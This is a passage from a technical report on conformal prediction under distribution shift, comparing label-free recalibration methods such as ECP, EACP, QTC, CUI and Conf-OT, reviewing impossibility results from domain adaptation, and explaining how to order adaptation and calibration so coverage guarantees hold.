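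Kasa and colleagues chose both the quantile and the exponent empirically, not from a theorem. They tried different entropy quantiles and found that 1 − α worked well for all but the most severe shifts. To choose the exponent, they used target labels to compute the scaling factor each dataset needed, and plotted its logarithm against the logarithm of u. The slope was between 1 and 2 for mild and moderate shifts, which suggested the linear and quadratic versions. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, needed a higher power. An operator without labels could not repeat this comparison on a new dataset.

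The formula also depends on the number of classes, because the entropy of K probabilities is at most log K. With natural logarithms, this maximum is 0.69 for two classes, so u can never exceed 1 and ECP never changes the sets. With three classes, the largest possible factor is 1.10 in the linear version and 1.21 in the quadratic one.

### Results at 90% target coverage

In the 2024 version of their paper, Kasa and colleagues tested the methods on six shifted image datasets. For the ImageNet experiments, they calibrated a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 25,000 unshifted images. Each cell below gives coverage and the average number of labels per prediction set.

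| Target data | Split conformal | ETA alone | Quadratic ECP | Quadratic EACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 81% / 2.5 | 81% / 2.5 | 91% / 7.6 | 91% / 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 50% / 3.4 | 62% / 3.0 | 72% / 23.3 | 80% / 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 3% / 3.4 | 5% / 3.6 | 27% / 15.1 | 30% / 10.1 or 19.1 |
| iWildCam (animals at new camera sites) | 84% / 3.9 | 84% / 3.8 | 88% / 5.5 | 89% / 5.6 |
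| RXRX1 (cells from new experimental batches) | 84% / 82 | 87% / 100 | 90% / 137 | 93% / 177 |
| FMOW (satellite images from later years) | 87% / 6.2 | 87% / 6.5 | 96% / 15.3 | 94% / 16.4 |

(The paper gives two different set sizes for EACP on ImageNet-A.)

On ImageNet-V2, all of the improvement in coverage came from scaling. ETA did not improve coverage, and adding it to quadratic ECP only made the sets slightly larger. Linear EACP covered 86% with 4.5 labels per set, so gaining the last five points of coverage nearly doubled the set size. On ImageNet-R, the weight updates clearly helped, since EACP had higher coverage and smaller sets than ECP. Both scaling and weight updates were necessary under strong artificial noise, where coverage was 7% with split conformal prediction, 54% with ETA alone, 38% with quadratic ECP and 84% with quadratic EACP.

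ImageNet-A contains real photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, and the model in the table is also a ResNet-50. Even with quadratic EACP, its prediction sets included the true label for only 30% of the photographs. On the same images, a larger vision transformer had coverage of 47% before scaling and 76% with quadratic EACP. The method's performance therefore depends on whether the model gives the true label a reasonable probability when it makes a mistake.

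On the satellite images, split conformal prediction fell only three points short of its target coverage, but quadratic ECP overshot it by six, with prediction sets averaging 15 of the 62 labels. Linear ECP would have been better there, with 93% coverage and an average of 10 labels. On ImageNet-R, even quadratic ECP did not enlarge the prediction sets enough. Choosing between the two versions requires knowing how severe the shift is, which the entropy was supposed to measure.

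Adaptation can also undo part of the benefit of scaling. When Kasa and colleagues replaced ETA with Tent on the iWildCam images, quadratic scaling gave 89% coverage without weight updates and 85% with them. The design carries this risk because EACP enlarges the sets when entropy is high, but first trains the model to lower that entropy. If the updates increase the model's confidence in wrong answers, u falls when it should rise.

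### An independent test

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, tested linear ECP on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 with fixed weights and a 90% coverage target. At the highest severity, ECP raised average coverage from 30% to 86%, with 282 labels per set. When they resampled the images so that the class frequencies also changed, coverage with ECP was only 31%, with four labels per set.

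This collapse is hard to interpret. Changing the mix of classes should not make the model confident on heavily corrupted images, so the entropy should have stayed high. The figures without label shift also fit poorly with the original results. Linear scaling should produce smaller sets than quadratic scaling, yet Kasa and colleagues found that even quadratic ECP covered only 38% of labels under the strongest Gaussian noise, 60% under the strongest contrast change and 68% under the strongest motion blur. The ECP formula that Correia and Louizos print would shrink the sets for the score they use, but the sets grow in their results. The two implementations may differ, so the test is weak evidence that label shift in particular causes ECP to fail.

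In the experiment, calibrating the same fixed model on labelled target images gave 90% coverage at the highest severity, with prediction sets averaging 339 of the 1,000 labels. Moving a common threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so reaching the same coverage with much smaller sets requires improving the model itself.

Correia and Louizos also propose a method that uses unlabelled target images to weight the source calibration examples. The score of a target image's true label is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels for that image. Collecting these extremes over many unlabelled images gives two distributions, with the unknown distribution of true-label scores between them. They choose the weights to minimise an upper bound on the difference in coverage between source and target, averaged over all error levels α. The user then takes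 the threshold from the weighted calibration scores.

The extremes are usually far apart, so a second version replaces them with two guesses. One guess scores a label drawn at random for each image, as if the model were uninformative, and the other scores a label drawn from the model's probabilities, as if they were correct. The true distribution need not lie between these two, although it did in most of Correia and Louizos's tests. At the highest severity, the version with extremes covered 75% of the labels, and the version with guesses covered 84%, with 266 labels per set. When the class frequencies also changed, the two versions had nearly the same coverage. The bound is not very informative about the particular error level a user has chosen. Correia and Louizos derived a version for a single α, but found it too loose to be useful in most cases. They also advise checking for a shift first,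 because the new weights can make coverage worse when there is none.

### Shifts that keep changing

Road conditions keep changing. Online conformal methods handle this by observing the true label after every prediction. They raise the threshold after a miss and lower it after a success, which can keep the long-run miss rate near α under any sequence of shifts. Kasa and colleagues compared their methods with several online methods on a stream of ImageNet-C images with randomly chosen corruptions, whose severity rose gradually from 1 to 5 and then fell.

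| Method | Uses target labels | Average coverage | Average set size | Coverage error in the worst 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | No | 59% | 3.1 | 70 points |
| ETA alone | No | 69% | 2.9 | 52 points |
| Quadratic ECP | No | 84% | 36.6 | 35 points |
| Quadratic EACP | No | 88% | 22.4 | 20 points |
| SAOCP | Yes | 79% | 145 | 24 points |
| FACI | Yes | 90% | 101 | 7 points |
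| MAGL | Yes | 90% | 117 | 6 points |

The last column gives the largest departure from the target over any 128 consecutive images. On average, EACP came within two points of the best methods that use labels, and its sets were less than a quarter the size of theirs. Over short stretches, it was much less reliable than FACI and MAGL. When the severity jumped back and forth between 1 and 5, EACP averaged 86%, with a worst error of 28 points, while FACI averaged 90%, with a worst error of 9.

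Kasa and colleagues attribute the smaller sets partly to the weight updates, which the online methods in this comparison did not have. An online method running on a model that ETA had updated might also have produced smaller sets. The comparison therefore shows that adaptation helps under continuous shift, but not that entropy can replace labels when setting the threshold.

*Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that keep updating themselves as conditions change. Such a model learns from its own predictions, so early mistakes can lead to further ones. The Conformal Uncertainty Indicator (CUI) keeps a small labelled calibration set from the source (50 to 500 examples in the experiments). It runs these examples and each new batch through both the original model and the current one, then joins the two models' outputs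 for each image. It measures the difference between every calibration image and every test image with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and adds up the results. The total, ρ, estimates the shift.

In this report's notation, CUI raises the threshold to λ + bρ, where b is a factor chosen in advance. (The printed formula subtracts the correction, but according to the text, the correction is meant to add labels.) In the next weight update, an image with a single label in its set counts fully, and images with larger sets count less.

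In one comparison with a 90% target, split conformal prediction covered 37% of the labels during continual adaptation, QTC 56% and CUI 86%. Their sets averaged 0.5, 1.1 and 9.3 labels, respectively. QTC started well but fell behind as the model's errors accumulated, and Lyu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the current model alone. Using the set sizes to guide adaptation lowered the classification error from 35.2% to 32.7%. Across three datasets and six adaptation methods, CUI's coverage was always slightly below the target, between 84% and 90%.

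Lyu and colleagues found that a small factor b corrects too little and a large one too much, and an operator without labels cannot tell which is happening. The estimate ρ is positive even when there is no shift, because images of different classes already produce different outputs. It is also a sum over pairs of images, so it grows with the size of the batch and of the calibration set, and a value of b that works for one setup may fail for another.

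Other recent methods calibrate on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels. Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025), in *Calibrating Without Labels*, do this without source data and report coverage comparable to that of calibration with true labels across more than 100 shifts. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves lower bounds on coverage for a related method under assumptions about the shift.

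### Confident mistakes

All these methods assume that a model's predictions become less confident when it makes more mistakes. Kasa and colleagues support this with a plot of many datasets, in which higher average entropy goes with a lower average probability for the true label. The pattern is useful, but a new dataset may not follow it.

Suppose a new electric van makes up 30% of the traffic on the new road. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.995 for "lorry" and 0.001 for "van". The other 70% of images are like those from the old road, where the sets miss 10% of the labels. With the old threshold, the overall miss rate is now

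0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10% = 37%.

The new vans raise the classifier's average confidence, so the entropy quantile falls. If u was already below 1 on the old road, ECP leaves the sets unchanged and the miss rate stays at 37%.

QTC makes matters slightly worse. The least confident 10% of the new images all come from the familiar 70%, of which they make up about 14%. The same confidence level picks out 14% of the old images, so QTC-T gives β = 0.14. If the most confident tenth of the old images starts at 0.99, QTC-S gives 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37. The smaller value is 0.14, which is less strict than the original α of 0.10. The threshold therefore falls, and the miss rate rises to

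0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 14% = 40%.

A stronger entropy signal would not get the true label into ECP's prediction set either. With λ = 0.70, that would take a scaling factor of 300. With 20 classes, quadratic scaling can produce a factor of at most (log 20)², or about 9, even if the model gave every class equal probability on all the other images.

Yilmaz and Heckel, who proposed one of these methods, call recalibration from unlabelled data an "ill-posed problem", and Kasa and colleagues acknowledge "the loss of statistical guarantees" in theirs. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026), no label-free rule can find the right threshold for each class under every possible shift, though such rules can work on shifts with useful structure.

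There are practical reasons to use them anyway. Yilmaz and Heckel argue that natural shifts are hard to describe mathematically, and that methods built for the worst case produce needlessly large sets when the shift is mild. Kasa and colleagues add that users should be able to learn something from the size of a set. With ETA alone, the sets stayed small even when they missed most of the true labels. With EACP, larger sets tended to accompany lower coverage, so a user who suddenly received twenty labels instead of three had some warning that the model was performing poorly. With the electric vans, a user would get no such warning, because the sets would contain only the label "lorry".

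## What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

QTC and ECP failed on the electric vans because the classifier was confident that they were lorries. A better confidence measure might catch that mistake, but no method that relies on unlabelled data can catch every mistake of this kind. Two target distributions can produce the same images and differ only in the labels. Without target labels, a method has to treat the two alike, so its prediction sets will fail on one unless they are large enough for both.

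### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose half the images from the new road show a vehicle model that never appeared on the old road. The only classes are "van" and "lorry", and the law separates them by permitted weight, which is not visible in a photograph. Every vehicle of the new model is a van in one possible world and a lorry in the other.

1. The operator has labelled images from the old road and unlabelled images from the new one. Both worlds produce these data with the same probabilities, because they differ only in labels that the operator does not have.
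2. A label-free rule computes its prediction sets from these data, perhaps with the help of random numbers. It therefore returns any given set with the same probability in both worlds.
3. The operator does not know which world is real, so a guarantee for the new road must hold in both.
4. The sets for the new model must therefore contain "van" often enough for the van world and "lorry" often enough for the lorry world.

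To put numbers on this, assume that the sets always contain the true label for the familiar half of the images. If a is the share of the new model's sets that contain "van", coverage in the van world is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × a,

which reaches 90% only if a is at least 80%. The same holds for "lorry" in the lorry world. The sets for the new model must therefore contain at least 1.6 labels on average. For example, the rule could return both labels for 60% of these images, only "van" for 20% and only "lorry" for 20%. If the operator knew that the new vehicles were vans, 0.8 labels would be enough: "van" for 80% of the images and an empty set for the rest.

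The cost depends on how common the unfamiliar images are. If they make up a share r of the target, each label must appear in at least 1 − α/r of their sets. With more classes there are more possible worlds, one for each class that the new model might belong to. For α = 0.1, the minimum requirements are:

| Share of unfamiliar images | How often each label must appear | Average set size, 2 classes | Average set size, 20 classes |
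|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 16 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.8 | 18 |

If at most 10% of images are unfamiliar, the rule can miss every one of them and still reach 90% coverage, provided that it never misses a familiar image. As the share rises above 10%, the sets for unfamiliar images soon include most of the labels.

Randomisation does not help. Tossing a coin between "van" and "lorry" covers half of the new vehicles in either world, for an overall coverage of 75%, because the coin is unrelated to the true class. More unlabelled images would improve the estimate of how common the new vehicles are, but they are equally common in both worlds. Test-time adaptation does not help either, because it works from the same images and so produces the same adapted model in both worlds, whether it changes the weights, the temperature or the class frequencies.

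### How a good average hides a failing class

The example used marginal coverage, which is the average over all target images. Class-conditional coverage is stricter because it requires 90% for vans and lorries separately. Marginal coverage can hide the failure of a rare class, as it hid the failure of group B earlier.

Han and colleagues measured both kinds of coverage under several shifts, with a 90% target. They compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class, calibrating both on source labels.

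| Source → target | Classes | Marginal coverage, single threshold | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, single → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: clip art → photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet: sketches → photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |
| CIFAR-100: clean → noisy images | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
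| NTU: human actions from a new camera view | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| NTU → N-UCLA: actions recorded by another sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |

On Office-Home, the single threshold looked too cautious because marginal coverage was eight points above the target, but its prediction sets left out the correct label for four in five images of one class. If all 65 classes were equally common, an average coverage of 99.3% across the other 64 would be enough to produce that marginal coverage.

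Using a separate threshold for each class nearly fixed the failure on Office-Home but did not help with actions recorded by another sensor. On DomainNet it helped the worst class, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues note that the outcome cannot be predicted from the source thresholds alone. The guarantee for separate thresholds holds only if each class's scores have the same distribution in the source and the target, which an operator cannot check without target labels.

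### The price of covering every class

Han and colleagues also prove a class-conditional version of the two-worlds argument. They fix the source distribution, the score and the distribution of target inputs, but place no restriction on the target labels given those inputs. They then choose a class c and two separate regions of inputs, A and B, that both occur in the target. The same small part of B belongs to c in both worlds, but all of A belongs to c in one world and none of it does in the other.

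Let m be the share of target inputs in A, and μ the share that lie in B and belong to c. In the world where A belongs to c, it makes up a share

θ = m / (m + μ)

of that class. The construction chooses μ small enough for θ to exceed α. A rule that covers c must then include the label c in at least (θ − α)/θ of the sets for A. In the other world, all these inclusions are wrong. The average set there is larger than the best valid rule would need by at least

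β = m(θ − α)/θ.

Suppose 30% of the road images show the new model and 10% show familiar vans. If the new vehicles are vans, they make up 75% of all vans. Even if the set for every familiar van includes "van", covering 90% of all vans requires "van" in 0.65/0.75, or about 87%, of the sets for the new model. If the new vehicles are lorries, including "van" in those sets adds an average of 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26 unnecessary labels per road image.

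The proposition also requires every input in A to have a score for c that exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the scores for c in B by some fixed gap. The two worlds then need different thresholds for c, and the unlabelled data cannot show which is right. The increase in set size does not depend on this gap. It also does not result from using thresholds, because Han and colleagues compare against the best valid rule of any form.

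The proof allows for randomised rules by giving the rule the same random numbers in both worlds, so the same input always produces the same set. Han and colleagues ran the construction on 180 pairs of simulated target distributions. The outputs were identical within every pair, and the measured cost differed from the formula by at most 0.0058.

Class-conditional coverage also makes small unfamiliar groups matter. If the new model accounts for only 1% of images, a 90% marginal guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets for those images all omit the correct label. But if familiar vans account for another 1%, the new model could be half of all vans, and "van" must then appear in at least 80% of the new model's sets to guarantee 90% coverage for the class. Including the label that often adds only 0.008 labels per image on average, but a rule that leaves it out could miss half of all vans.

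### Earlier limits on domain adaptation

The same reasoning appeared earlier in research on domain adaptation, where a learner uses labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs to find a classifier for the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this possible:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured by the classifiers under consideration.
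- At least one of these classifiers has a low error on both source and target.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when source and target inputs are similar and some classifier works on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition, whatever the algorithm and however large the samples.

One construction places the source inputs at the odd points of a fine grid on a line and the target inputs at the even points. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both, so classifiers that divide the line at a single point can barely distinguish the two distributions. All source points have label 0. The target points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the covariate shift assumption holds in both cases because no point occurs in both source and target. Any classifier's target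 error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

If a classifier makes a single guess per image, the frequencies of "van" and "lorry" must also add up to 100%. Prediction sets can include both labels, which is how the sum reached 160% in the road example. The missing information therefore makes a classifier less accurate and forces a valid prediction-set rule to return larger sets.

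Ben-David and colleagues also show how much can depend on an assumption that the learner cannot check from its data. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a cut-off and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. On the source, the best cut-off is 0.7, which gives label 0 to every target input. Weighting the source examples to resemble the target leaves only those above 0.9, all with label 1, and moves the cut-off to 1. With the same data, weighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the shift is a covariate shift, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the labels between 0.9 and 1 have flipped.

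The grid example may look like a trick, since source and target have no inputs in common. But Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that learning can remain hard when they overlap. In their theorem, every input is at least half as probable under the source as under the target, and the learner knows a very simple class of classifiers, one of which makes no errors on the target. Even so, there are problems where an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires at least

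√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples, counting labelled source and unlabelled target examples together, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels have 2⁶⁴ possible values. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 3.3 billion examples. Covariate shift fixes the label of an input that appears in both samples, but with so many possible inputs, hardly any do.

The same work also shows that in some of these settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of source labels need not grow with the number of possible inputs. The theorem is about learning a classifier, which is harder than calibrating a threshold for an existing score. Calibration requires only an average loss on the target, not the right label for each input.

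### Always valid, seldom useful

A coverage guarantee is still possible despite these results. A rule that returns both "van" and "lorry" for every image has 100% coverage for each class in every possible world, and it needs no target labels. But without further assumptions, the operator cannot have a rule that is valid in every possible world and also returns sets as small as the actual world allows.

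Systems that can decline to answer raise the same problem. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that such a system can easily meet a limit on its share of wrong answers by answering almost nothing, so they also require it to answer a minimum share of target questions. Their procedure either certifies that the system meets both requirements or refuses to certify it. It refused to certify a question-answering system calibrated on Wikipedia questions (the SQuAD dataset) and used on news articles (NewsQA).

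The impossibility result also concerns worst cases, so it does not contradict the good results of QTC and ECP on several image datasets. But success on those datasets does not show that a new dataset is like them.

### Ruling out the other world

A coverage guarantee with useful prediction sets requires an assumption that rules out some of the possible relationships between target inputs and labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only if the assumption, together with the source distribution and the target inputs, leaves one possible distribution of labels given those inputs. Accuracy is the coverage of sets that contain only the top label, so determining the coverage of arbitrary sets is at least as hard.

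Covariate shift meets this condition if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data, which then provide all the label probabilities. They provide none for the new vehicle, so assuming covariate shift does not help there. Label shift also meets the condition if the classes have distinguishable inputs. But an operator who knows that one of these two assumptions holds, without knowing which, may still be unable to determine the target label probabilities.

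In the earlier flu example, the classifier gave flu probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two symptom patterns, and 74% of winter patients showed the first. Under label shift, 80% of the winter patients have flu. Under covariate shift, the original probabilities still hold, so 69% have flu. Suppose the prediction set contains only the more probable diagnosis.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
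| All patients missed | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with flu missed | 10% | 4% |
| Patients without flu missed | 10% | 24% |

The clinic's unlabelled records are identical in both cases, and marginal coverage happens to be 90% in both, but coverage of patients without flu is 90% in one and 76% in the other. Unlabelled records could sometimes rule out label shift. If 95% of patients had shown the first pattern, no mixture of the two groups could explain it, since the pattern occurs in only 90% of flu patients. But records that are compatible with label shift do not prove that it occurred.

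Source labels can determine target labels even when the source and target have no inputs in common. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give an example with inputs on a circle, where the learner knows that a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. Diametrically opposite points must then have different labels, so if the source covers one quarter of the circle and the target covers the opposite quarter, the source labels determine every target label. If the target is instead the quarter next to the source, even the best learner has an average error of 12.5%.

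*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) describes a weaker assumption, that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Under this assumption, and under covariate shift with overlap, the error from copying the nearest source example's label is bounded. In d dimensions, though, one term of the bound shrinks only as fast as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is here the number of source examples. With nine dimensions, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many examples, and images have thousands of dimensions.

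Dong and colleagues also argue against requiring a guarantee to hold in every possible world. They consider worst-case results too pessimistic because rare, difficult cases dominate them, and assume instead that the learner knows how probable each world is. The best classifier then chooses the most probable label for each input, given all the data. On the new road, an operator who was 95% sure that the new vehicles were vans could return only "van" for them. If the sets still covered all the familiar images, average coverage over the two worlds would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 97.5%, but coverage in the lorry world would be 50%. The average depends on the operator's 95% estimate, which the operator cannot check using the unlabelled images.

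Target labels would distinguish the two worlds directly, and Han and colleagues calculate how many labels each class needs. Without target labels, the operator can assume covariate shift with overlap. Even then, *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that no non-trivial prediction set can have guaranteed coverage in finite samples if both the likelihood ratio and the label probabilities are unknown.

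## Fitting adaptation into the calibration procedure

An assumption such as covariate shift can make a useful guarantee on the new road possible, but adapting the classifier can still invalidate that guarantee, even if the two roads are identical. Calibration compares the scores of old and new images, and adaptation changes those scores. The comparison remains valid only if the operator adapts, scores and calibrates in the right order.

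Call the adapted model a map, since it takes an image and returns class probabilities. Write s_A(x, y) for the score of label y for image x under the map A. Split conformal prediction needs the n + 1 scores

s_A(x₁, y₁), …, s_A(xₙ, yₙ), s_A(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)

to be exchangeable, where the last score belongs to the new example. Conformal risk control (CRC) needs the same of the n + 1 losses, viewed as functions of λ. The origin of A does not matter in either proof, provided that the new example influenced A in the same way as each calibration example did, or that none of them influenced it.

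### Old thresholds and one-sided adaptation

The simplest mistake is to keep the old threshold after adaptation, as the earlier temperature example showed. EACP does this, which is one reason it has no guarantee. The operator has to re-score the calibration images with the adapted map and choose λ again.

Re-scoring the calibration images is not enough to maintain coverage if the map was fitted to the new image alone. Suppose the classifier gives one of two labels a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4 on every image, and these probabilities are correct. The true label scores 0.4 on 60% of images and 0.6 on the rest. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, λ is almost certainly 0.6, so every set contains both labels. Suppose the operator then takes a gradient step on each new image to lower the entropy of its predicted probabilities. This changes that image's probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05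 but hardly affects other images, so re-scoring the calibration images leaves λ near 0.6. The new image's less probable label now scores 0.95 and is excluded from the set, and coverage falls from 100% to 60%.

The reverse imbalance occurs when the calibration examples shape the map and the new example does not. In *LATA*, Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on nine medical image tasks with a 90% coverage target. They fitted a linear classifier to the calibration labels, which raised accuracy from 50.2% to 67.1%, and then calibrated it on the same images. Coverage was only 84.2% because the classifier fitted those images better than new ones, which made λ too low.

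The remedy in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) is to adapt and calibrate jointly for each new image. The method adds the image to the labelled set under each candidate label in turn and refits the classifier each time, so the fit uses all n + 1 examples. In the same comparison, this gave 89.6% coverage with 2.9 labels per set, compared with 4.0 labels without adaptation. However, the number of refits grows with the number of classes, and adaptation without labels can avoid these refits altogether.

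### Adapting on separate images

The most straightforward valid order is the following:

1. Set aside some unlabelled images U from the new road.
2. Adapt the classifier on U, then freeze the resulting map A.
3. Re-score the calibration images through A and choose λ.
4. Use A and λ on new images that are not in U.

Once U is known, A is a fixed function, like a model trained on separate data. If U is independent of the calibration examples and the new example, knowing U does not change their joint distribution. Applying one fixed function to n + 1 exchangeable examples gives n + 1 exchangeable scores, so coverage is at least 1 − α for every possible U.

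*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this argument to combine several reliability scores into one. The combination preserves a high-probability guarantee if it is learned from data separate from the calibration set.

Images from a road camera can easily violate independence. If U contains the frame just before the new image, that frame probably shows the same van, so the classifier has already adapted to something very similar to the new image. The operator should take U from a different day, or at least leave a gap long enough for the traffic to change.

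### Adapting on calibration and test inputs together

An operator with a batch of new images may want to adapt the model on that batch. This is valid if the adaptation also uses the calibration images, without their labels, and doesn't distinguish them from the new ones. More precisely, reordering the pooled inputs must not change the adapted model (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023, *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*).

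With a single new image, reordering the n + 1 labelled examples leaves A unchanged and reorders the scores in the same way. The reordered examples have the same joint distribution as the originals, so the scores are exchangeable too.

To prove coverage for one of m new images, we can hold the other m − 1 inputs fixed. The map is still symmetric in the remaining n + 1 examples. If the new images are independent, fixing the others does not affect these examples, so the same proof applies. The other images need not resemble the calibration set. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) rely on this in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*. They learn a score from a pool in which some test points come from unknown distributions, and still bound the average share of false alarms among the points they flag.

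The argument extends to covariate shift with a known likelihood ratio w. Suppose someone reveals the n + 1 examples in no particular order. The probability that example i is the new one is then

w(xᵢ) / Σⱼ w(xⱼ).

A symmetric map depends only on the unordered collection of calibration examples and the new example, along with the other test inputs, so each example's adapted score is the same whichever one is new. The operator can therefore compute λ from the adapted scores, weighting each by the probability that its example is the new one. This also works with a map frozen beforehand. Without weights, the guarantee covers only new images that are exchangeable with the calibration set, and re-scoring does not make shifted images exchangeable.

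Some common adaptation methods break the symmetry in ways that are easy to overlook. Many networks normalise each feature by its mean and variance in the current batch. If the calibration images are in one batch and the new images in another, the network applies a different function to each group. In the extreme case, where a batch has one image and each feature has one value, subtracting the mean sets every feature to zero, so the network returns the same answer for every new image. Methods that learn to make calibration and test images look alike also use the forbidden information, because they need to know which group each image belongs to.

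Gazin and colleagues tested pooled adaptation on a simulated regression problem with 5,000 training points, 75 calibration points and 75 test points. The calibration and test inputs had gone through a different transformation from the training inputs. Coverage was right whether they ignored this difference, trained only on half of the calibration data, or adapted with all the unlabelled inputs, but adaptation gave much more accurate predictions. No weights were necessary because the shift was between training and calibration.

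After pooling, the adapted scores are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same pool. The high-probability guarantees described earlier assume independence, so they do not apply here. Gazin and colleagues prove a substitute guarantee for the current test batch, provided that all n + m examples are exchangeable. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images, their formula gives 90% confidence that the share of misses in the batch exceeds α by no more than about six percentage points. The bound holds for all values of α at once, so the user may choose α after seeing the sets.

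### Conf-OT: rebalancing the classes

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) applies pooled adaptation to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with descriptions of the classes. CLIP can identify classes it was not specifically trained on, but it may assign too much probability to some of them. The paper's method, Conf-OT, corrects this with optimal transport, a technique for moving probability from one arrangement to another under fixed totals.

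Conf-OT builds a table with one row per class and one column per image, covering the calibration and test images together, in which each entry is the exponential of a logit. It rescales the rows so that each class's row sums to a prescribed share m of the total, then rescales the columns so that they all have the same sum. Three rounds of this are enough in practice. Conf-OT then normalises each column to sum to 1 and uses the results as class probabilities in ordinary split conformal prediction.

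Scaling a row multiplies the probability of one class by the same factor for every image, and scaling the columns only renormalises. Conf-OT is therefore similar to prior correction, with factors chosen so that the average adapted prediction equals m. Suppose a pool has two images with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for "van", the only other class is "lorry", and m is 0.5 for each class. Multiplying the lorry probabilities by 2.45 before renormalising changes the van probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38, which average 0.5. "Lorry" is now the more probable class for the second image.

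Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested Conf-OT on 15 datasets, including ImageNet, satellite images, cars, food and textures. They split each test set in half for calibration and testing, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives average coverage and set size for one version of CLIP at a 90% coverage target. APS scores a label by adding up the probabilities of the labels ranked above it, and RAPS adds a penalty that discourages large sets.

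| Score | No adaptation | Conf-OT, equal class shares | Conf-OT, class shares from calibration labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 89.9% / 5.5 | 90.0% / 5.3 | 90.0% / 4.4 |
| APS | 90.0% / 9.9 | 90.0% / 8.7 | 89.9% / 7.6 |
| RAPS | 90.0% / 8.1 | 90.0% / 7.6 | 90.0% / 6.7 |

Adaptation shrank the sets by about a fifth without changing coverage, and it added only 1.1 seconds for 50,000 ImageNet images. But the calibration and test halves came from the same dataset. Even when that dataset was far from ordinary photographs, as with ImageNet-Sketch, the operator would have had labelled images of the same kind to calibrate on. The experiment therefore does not test whether coverage holds when the distribution changes between calibration and test, as it might from one road to another.

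### When class shares come from the calibration labels

The last column of the table shows the standard version of Conf-OT, which takes m from the calibration labels. The new image's label does not contribute to m, so swapping the new example with a calibration example can change the map, and the symmetry does not strictly hold.

Bozorgtabar and colleagues offer a similar option in LATA. They argue that it preserves exchangeability because the method computes the shares once and applies the same correction to calibration and test images. Applying the same correction to both groups is not sufficient. The linear classifier that reached only 84.2% coverage was also the same for both groups, but it fell short because the calibration labels had shaped it.

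This can fail badly in extreme cases. With 99 calibration images and a million equally common classes, for example, Conf-OT gives a share of zero to every class absent from the calibration labels, so those classes get zero probability on every image. The true label of each calibration image has a positive probability and scores below 1, so λ is also below 1. A new image almost certainly belongs to an absent class, in which case its true label scores exactly 1 and is left out of the prediction set. Coverage is therefore below 0.01%, whatever level the user requested.

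The effect is much weaker with more examples per class. On ImageNet, the calibration half has 25 images per class, so an image's own label accounts for 4% of its class's share. This slightly favours the true labels of calibration images and lowers λ a little. Any loss of coverage in the experiments was too small to see. LATA also smooths the shares to avoid zeros and raises them to the power 0.2, which further weakens the influence of any one label. We can therefore expect approximate coverage, although the theorem no longer applies.

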